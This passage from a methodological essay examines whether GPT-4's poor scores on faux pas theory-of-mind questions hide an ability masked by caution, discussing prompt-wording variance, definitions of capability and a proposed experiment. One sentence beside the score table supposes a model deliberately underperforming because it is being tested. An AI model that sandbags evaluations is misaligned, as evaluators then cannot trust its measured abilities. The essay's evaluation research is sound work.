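| 5 | 9 points | 19 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 25 points |
| 20 | 15 points | 30 points |

A spread of 8 points could arise by chance, even if wording has no effect on the model's accuracy. A model with a fixed 60% chance of getting each question right would vary by that much from run to run on a test of 38 questions.

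In Ku's study, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53% on a short test of 77 questions with the simple prompt, 60% with the expert role and 70% when told to reply with only a letter. These differences were statistically significant, but on the 1,037 questions the same prompts gave 63%, 62% and 63%. Someone who had seen only the short test might have concluded that letting the model explain its answers had concealed 17 points of ability.

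Selecting among paraphrases of the answers can also raise scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a way of scoring multiple-choice questions that uses, for each option, the paraphrase to which the model gives the highest probability. When the researchers paraphrased only the correct option, scores rose by 5 to 9 points, because the correct option had several chances to receive the highest probability and each wrong option had one.

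Strachan and colleagues report a single likelihood wording and give a reason for choosing it, so there is no sign that they picked the best of many. A 40-point gain can therefore be compared with the difference between two random equivalent wordings, which has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single wording. If the standard deviation for a single wording is 8 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 11, so a 40-point gain would be 3.5 standard deviations and very unlikely to arise by chance. With the standard deviation of nearly 16 points reported for Llama-2-70B-chat, the same gain would be only 1.8 standard deviations, and about one pair of wordings in fourteen would differ by at least that much in one direction or the other.

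GPT-4 was a much better model than Llama 2, so the smaller figure is probably closer to GPT-4's spread across wordings. But nobody measured that spread on these stories. The 15 sessions repeated one wording of the plain question, and the group didn't try others, such as "Was Lisa aware that the curtains were new?" or "Had anyone told Lisa about the curtains?"

### Picking the best and picking the worst

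Format sensitivity by itself isn't evidence for or against hidden competence. Suppose a model scores 70% with one wording and 50% with another that means the same. Someone who believes in hidden competence will say that the model can do the task but the second wording interfered. A sceptic will say that rewording wouldn't affect a model that really understood the task, so a cue in the first wording must have contributed to the 70%.

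Quoting only a model's accuracy under the worst wording is the same statistical mistake as quoting only its accuracy under the best. If accuracy averages 60% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of ten wordings will score about 72% and the worst about 48%, a gap of roughly 25 points with no change in the model's ability.

According to Romanou and colleagues, Cao and colleagues regard the worst score across prompts as a lower bound on capability that is more informative than the average. The worst score matters in practice because a chatbot's developer can't control how people phrase their questions. But the lowest of ten noisy scores understates how well the model would do on new questions, even with that same wording. Choosing the wording on one set of questions and measuring it on another corrects this, and also corrects the opposite error for the highest score,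 because any advantage or disadvantage that was due to luck will mostly disappear.

The average over wordings avoids this mistake but depends on which wordings go into it. Scherrer and colleagues note that the analyst has to choose the weights and that different choices can change the result. GPT-4's average on the faux pas stories would be low with nine plain questions and one likelihood question, and high if those proportions were reversed. It makes more sense to average each kind separately and compare the two. With ten wordings of each kind and a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error would be about 2.5 points for each average and about 3.6 for their difference, so a gain of 10 points would be hard to explain by which wordings were chosen.

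## From a higher score to a hidden ability: the argument and its controls

When a model's score rises by far more than equivalent wordings usually differ, something about the likelihood question probably caused the rise. The caution hypothesis is one explanation, and the argument for it runs roughly like this:

1. When the model failed the plain question, it gave non-committal answers rather than wrong ones.
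2. Answering the likelihood question takes the same inference as answering the plain question.
3. The likelihood question gives no help with that inference.
4. Neither guessing nor response bias explains the higher score.
5. So the model could make the inference all along, and caution hid it.

Strachan and colleagues don't lay out their argument in these steps, but it depends on all of them. Its conclusion also combines two claims, that the model could work out what Lisa knew and that it did so when it answered the plain question. The first may be true without the second, and then the model had no answer to be cautious about.

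### Hedges, weaker questions and chance

The GPT models' failures were clearly non-committal, since the models almost never answered that the speaker knew. But a hedge can have several causes. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) advise social scientists to consider four explanations when a language model fails a task. The task may be beyond any language model, it may be beyond only the model they chose, the model's later training may interfere with an ability it has, or their prompt may fail to draw that ability out. Caution is an example of interference from training. They warn against blaming the model for a bad prompt, and also against endlessly rewriting the prompt when the model can't do the task.

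A single hedge may also be an accident. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that any failed item can result from unstable output, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer, so it defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items. The control is to repeat each story in separate chats, record hedges separately from wrong answers, and look at each story's results.

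GPT-4's plain scores varied widely from story to story, so it wasn't following a simple policy of never going beyond the text. It could have been drawing a conclusion only when the evidence passed some threshold. Becky arrives after the class has heard about Simon, which nearly settles what she knew, while the curtains story leaves more for the reader to infer. But GPT-4 may also have been able to make the inference in some stories and not in others.

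The argument assumes that both questions require the same inference, which is true only for ranking the two possibilities. Evidence that slightly favors one possibility is enough to answer the likelihood question but not to justify a flat "no", so the control is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers.

GPT-4 scored perfectly, well above the guessing baseline. It also largely passed the control for response bias, although it was never asked the plain question about those stories.

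### Revealing an inference or prompting it

The weakest premise is that the likelihood question gives no help. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil whether 91 is prime, and she says she can't tell. The teacher then asks whether 91 is more likely to be prime or a multiple of 7. The pupil divides 91 by 7, gets 13 and answers correctly. She could divide all along, but she wasn't holding back an answer, because she worked it out only after the second question suggested trying 7.

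The likelihood question may have done the same for GPT-4. "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" mentions only the possibility that she knew, while the likelihood question also mentions the possibility that she didn't. A model that had not considered Lisa's ignorance could then check it against the story and find that it fits. This would produce the same perfect score as caution, so we can't tell from the score which happened.

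Strachan and colleagues changed two things at once, what the question asks for and which possibilities it mentions. Two more wordings would separate them:

| | Mentions only that Lisa knew | Mentions both possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fact | Did Lisa know the curtains were new? | Did Lisa know or not know that the curtains were new? |
| Asks about likelihood | How likely is it that Lisa knew the curtains were new? | Is it more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know the curtains were new? |

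If a model hedges on both factual questions and does well on both likelihood questions, mentioning ignorance made no difference. If it stops hedging whenever a question mentions both possibilities, even a factual question, caution about stating facts is a poor explanation.

The phrase "didn't know" in the likelihood question doesn't reveal the right answer, because the question includes it in every version of a story, even when the speaker did know. In the control experiment, GPT-4 still had to use Amanda's remark to choose, though the wording could have prompted it to make the inference.

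People also make judgments they would never have volunteered when they are given a list of options. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an experiment with images that look meaningless to people but that image-recognition software confidently labels as familiar objects. Nobody shown one such pattern of bars and swirls would call it a crossword puzzle. But when people had to choose among labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", they agreed with the software more often than chance. Something in the images guided their choices, but it would be wrong to say that they had seen a crossword puzzle and been too cautious to mention it.

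Strachan and colleagues come close to accepting this objection. In their discussion, they write that GPT models may be able to make such inferences but "do not compute these inferences spontaneously" to reduce uncertainty. But they define hyperconservatism as withholding an inference that the model has already made. Both descriptions can't be true of the same reply, because GPT-4 couldn't withhold the inference that Lisa was unaware if it hadn't made it.

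The remark may just be loosely worded, but it fits some of the evidence better than the official hypothesis does. Most of the hedged replies didn't mention the right answer even as a possibility, which is odd if the model had already ranked it first. But GPT-4 answered "no" to more than half of the plain questions. Unless those answers came from a bias towards "no", GPT-4 sometimes made the inference unprompted.

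A better test would prompt the inference without making the final question any easier to answer. Researchers could ask the model to describe what each person in the story knew when they spoke, and then put the plain question. There are three likely results:

- The model writes that Lisa probably had no idea the curtains were new, and then answers "no". This suggests that it hadn't made the inference before, although a cautious model might also drop its hedge to stay consistent with what it had just written.
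- It writes that Lisa probably had no idea, and then says it is unclear whether she knew. Here the caution is visible within a single reply.
- It writes that the story doesn't say what Lisa knew. This fits inability, but also a caution that extends to describing characters.

The difference matters to users. If a model is withholding answers, telling it to give its best judgment may be enough. But if it makes the inference only when a question mentions the right possibility, users have to know what to ask. Someone who pastes in a conversation with a friend and asks for a summary would get no warning of a tactless remark, because the request doesn't mention what anyone knew.

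### What counts as having the ability

Even if the likelihood question prompted the inference, one could say that GPT-4 had the ability, because it made the inference when asked. Whether that is right depends on what counts as having an ability.

Firestone, a psychologist who studies vision, treats competence as what a system knows. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along, but poor control of their movements hid this knowledge. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

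Strachan's group treats the likelihood question like the puppet show. The comparison is imperfect because the babies only had to look, not say whether the object was more likely to fall or float. Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to "No" and "Yes" on the plain question would be closer to measuring where babies look.

Another of Firestone's examples stretches the idea of competence too far. Many image-recognition networks label a picture of a cat with elephant-like skin "elephant", because they go by texture. Researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the object, and the networks then went by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape but didn't until their environment favored it. But retraining changes a network, so the result is evidence that it could learn to use shape, not that it already could. GPT-4 is a better candidate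 for hidden competence, because asking a different question doesn't retrain the model.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* instead defines competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and describes three kinds of obstacle that can conceal it. One is the task demands that Hu and Frank studied. Another is a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. In the paper's example, an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps has to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was "too big". The model favours "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more. The sentence is the same each time, so the extra steps can't have supplied a hint.

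The last kind of obstacle is interference between mechanisms. Small networks trained on a type of addition can learn a general method and still get new sums wrong, because memorized answers interfere until later training removes them. If caution exists as Strachan's group describes it, it may work similarly, with training against unsupported claims interfering with an inference the model has learned. The paper recommends looking inside models to find out, but outside researchers couldn't do this with GPT-4.

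This definition leaves open which conditions count as ideal, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. Language models did as well as people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Sceptics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run a computer program. The defenders think the program removes an irrelevant obstacle, but a sceptic could say that it solves part of the puzzle for the model.

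Someone could argue that committing to an explanation is part of understanding other people. Strachan and colleagues lean this way when they write that people reason about minds in order to act. On that view, a model too cautious to commit lacks part of the ability. It seems more useful to treat ranking the explanations as the ability and committing to one as a separate habit, since an instruction might change the habit without improving the ranking.

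Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that is easier to test. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They don't assume that models have intentions, so they count a model as trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output. To test this in practice, we can check whether the model's answer changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details do.

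In their example, a user tells a model to reply "57" whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model replies "57", which is correct. But it would give the same reply if the user changed 23 to 24, so it wasn't trying to add, and its success is no evidence that it can. This is a good reason to reject a claim by Argyle and colleagues that one success is enough to demonstrate a potential capacity. A single success may be a coincidence, and so may any number of successes on items with the same answer.

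By this test, LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score on the plain faux pas question is weak evidence that it can infer what a speaker knew. In the control experiment, its answers to the likelihood question barely changed when the neutral remark was replaced with one implying that the speaker knew. GPT-4's answers did change with the remarks, so it responds to at least one form of the question as if it were working out what the speaker knew. The definition requires only that, so it doesn't matter whether the question revealed the inference or prompted it.

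The plain question gives a less clear result. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding replies in which the model wasn't trying. Discarding GPT-4's hedges leaves roughly 135 answers, nearly all of them correct. But a model may answer "it is unclear" because it tried and failed to work out the answer, in which case the reply should count against it. One could test for this by changing the story so that the speaker obviously knew. If the model then answers "yes", it was attending to the evidence, and its original hedge counts as a failed attempt. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when few attempts remain, as with GPT-3.5, which hedged on almost every story.

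They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. For example, a model may be able to write harmful replies even though the system people use can't give them, because a filter blocks every one. The distinction fits GPT-4, which probably had some general ability to work out what a speaker didn't know but didn't reliably use it when people asked ordinary questions. This conclusion is weaker than the one Strachan's group drew, because it leaves open whether caution was the cause.

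### Equivalent tasks, different answers

All three definitions allow a success under favourable conditions to outweigh a failure under ordinary ones. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that theory of mind is a theory, a single set of principles about how mental states cause behaviour. A model that has such a theory should apply the same principles in different situations, and its predictions should agree with its explanations.

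The researchers tested GPT-4o with two imaginary situations with the same structure. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. They told the model what was in each container, what Jason believed was in it and which fruit he liked, then asked which container he would open. Combining all the possibilities gave 243 prompts.

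In the other situation, the character is at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each could be an action film, a romance or both. Waiting for the later film corresponds to walking to the basket, and preferring romance corresponds to preferring one of the fruits. Every prompt in the first situation therefore has a counterpart in the second with the same logical answer.

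GPT-4o did well on each task separately. Muchovej and colleagues compared its predictions with those of several simple programs. The closest match in both situations was the program that took beliefs, desires and costs into account, as people do. But when they compared the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to matching answers in the two situations, the correlations were mostly low:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two situations | 95% interval |
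|---|---|---|
| What the character would do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What the character believed | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What the character liked | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that the answers in one situation account for only about 23% of the variation in the other. The researchers also checked whether the model's answers were consistent within one situation. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, it should also predict that a Jason who likes oranges will walk to the basket. GPT-4o often failed this test, even under a lenient rule that accepted any inferred mental state from which it would predict the action.

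These results weaken the premise that the two faux pas questions require the same inference. A model can treat two tasks differently even if they are equivalent in theory, so GPT-4's success with one wording doesn't guarantee that it could make the same inference under another. The results also count against describing the hidden ability as "theory of mind" in general. At most, success on the likelihood question is evidence that GPT-4 can judge what speakers in short stories knew.

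The paper's title still claims more than the experiment can support. GPT-4o was fairly consistent when judging what someone believed, which is the task closest to the faux pas question. The situations may also differ in ways that matter, since an 85-minute wait isn't obviously equivalent to a walk of 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues don't report how strongly people's answers correlate, so it isn't clear how far GPT-4o falls short of people. They also required answers in a fixed computer format, which leaves little room for reasoning first and could account for some of the inconsistency. They tested only one model, in November 2024, and newer ones may do better.

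### What each pattern of scores leaves open

If researchers use some stories in which the speaker didn't know and some in which the speaker did, they can compare two changes in score instead of one. The table lists the possible results of replacing the plain question with the likelihood question.

| Change in score | Explanations left open |
|---|---|
| Rises on both kinds | Caution; an inference that the wording prompted; a task demand that the wording removed; guessing, if the model gets only about half of the previously hedged items right |
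| Rises on one kind, stays the same on the other | Response bias; caution about one answer only; a score on the other kind that was already near 100% |
| Rises on one kind, falls on the other | Response bias, perhaps alongside some real sensitivity to the stories |
| Stays the same on both kinds | Inability; indecision; caution so strong that it covers comparisons too; no caution in the first place |
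| Falls on one kind, stays the same on the other | A bias that the new wording introduced, such as a preference for the last option |
| Falls on both kinds | Trouble understanding the comparison, or another demand that the new wording added |

A model could also score low under either wording by deliberately underperforming because it is being tested.

The imaginary Model B belongs in the second row because its score rises steeply on the faux pas stories and hardly at all on the others. The faux pas likelihood test could show only the rise on the faux pas stories.

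A rise on both kinds rules out a fixed bias, but it doesn't favour caution over a prompted inference, because both explanations predict it. Only a result that they predict differently can separate them, such as the model's sensitivity to the story on the plain question.

If a likelihood question doesn't change the score, it becomes more probable that the model can't make the inference, especially if it chooses an option each time and is right only half the time. But if it keeps hedging, as GPT-4 sometimes did in the control experiment, its replies need a closer look. "Both are equally likely" suggests indecision or inability, while "I can't determine that" could still be caution.

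### A full experiment

A test of all the premises would start with new stories, perhaps 40, each in several versions. The control in the 2024 study left a gap because only speakers who didn't know said anything unkind. Crossing what the speaker knew with how she spoke would fill it:

| | Lisa didn't know the curtains were new | Lisa knew |
|---|---|---|
| Unkind remark | She calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones | She says she can't believe Jill has just paid for such horrible curtains |
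| Friendly remark | She asks whether those lovely curtains came with the house | She asks which shop Jill bought them from |

In a fifth, neutral version, Lisa only asks for a cup of tea. A good respondent should hedge more here, so this version would identify models that commit to an answer regardless of the evidence.

Researchers would ask the plain question and the likelihood question about every story version, along with the two other wordings that separate the effect of asking about likelihood from the effect of mentioning both possibilities. Five paraphrases of each of the four wordings would show how much scores vary with phrasing alone. Questions that mention both possibilities would be asked with the possibilities in each order. That makes 30 forms of the question for each of 200 story versions, or 6,000 prompts. Asking each prompt three times in separate chats gives 18,000 replies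 per model, which a program can easily collect. On a smaller set, the researchers could first ask the model to describe what each character knew.

People should answer the same items as the models. When Strachan and colleagues altered some false belief stories, for example by making the containers transparent, the GPT models did badly, but the 757 people they tested also failed on half of the alterations. For the new stories, collecting 50 answers to each version under both the plain and the likelihood question would require 20,000 in total. A thousand people could provide them by reading 20 stories each, with no one seeing two versions of the same story. Their answers would identify stories where the expected answer is doubtful, and give a fair comparison for each question.

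Markers would record each reply as "knew", "didn't know" or neither, and note any that declined to choose but still called one possibility more likely. The researchers should set these rules and state their predictions beforehand. As Argyle and colleagues advise, they should also publish the exact model, its settings, how and when they accessed it, and the full prompts.

The analysis can use two thresholds, as in the example of Model A. The model answers "didn't know" above the upper one, U, and "knew" below the lower one, L, and hedges in between. Each question then has its own estimates of

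caution = U − L

bias = (U + L)/2

sensitivity = average for stories where the speaker didn't know − average for stories where she did

all measured in units of the spread within each kind of story. On the plain question, Model A has thresholds of +2 and −2, so its caution is 4 and its bias is 0. On the likelihood question both thresholds are 0, so its caution disappears, while its sensitivity is 2 under both questions. The caution hypothesis predicts this pattern. If the likelihood question prompted the inference, sensitivity should be clearly higher on that question. A new lean towards "didn't know" would lower both thresholds.

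A model that hedges on almost every plain question gives too few definite answers to estimate its sensitivity. With an open model, researchers could use the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" instead. With a closed model, the data may be insufficient to distinguish caution from a prompted inference.

Researchers should also report the results for each story, because thousands of replies to 40 stories are still evidence from only 40 stories. A simple measure is the number of stories where the model's plain answers move towards "knew" when the speaker knows. If remarks made no difference and each story were equally likely to move either way, 30 or more of the 40 would move in the right direction only about once in 900 experiments. Researchers could also compare groups, such as stories where the speaker forgot something, like Richard, and stories where she never knew it, like Lisa. A model might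 be cautious about one group and unable to make the inference in the other, which a single average would not show.
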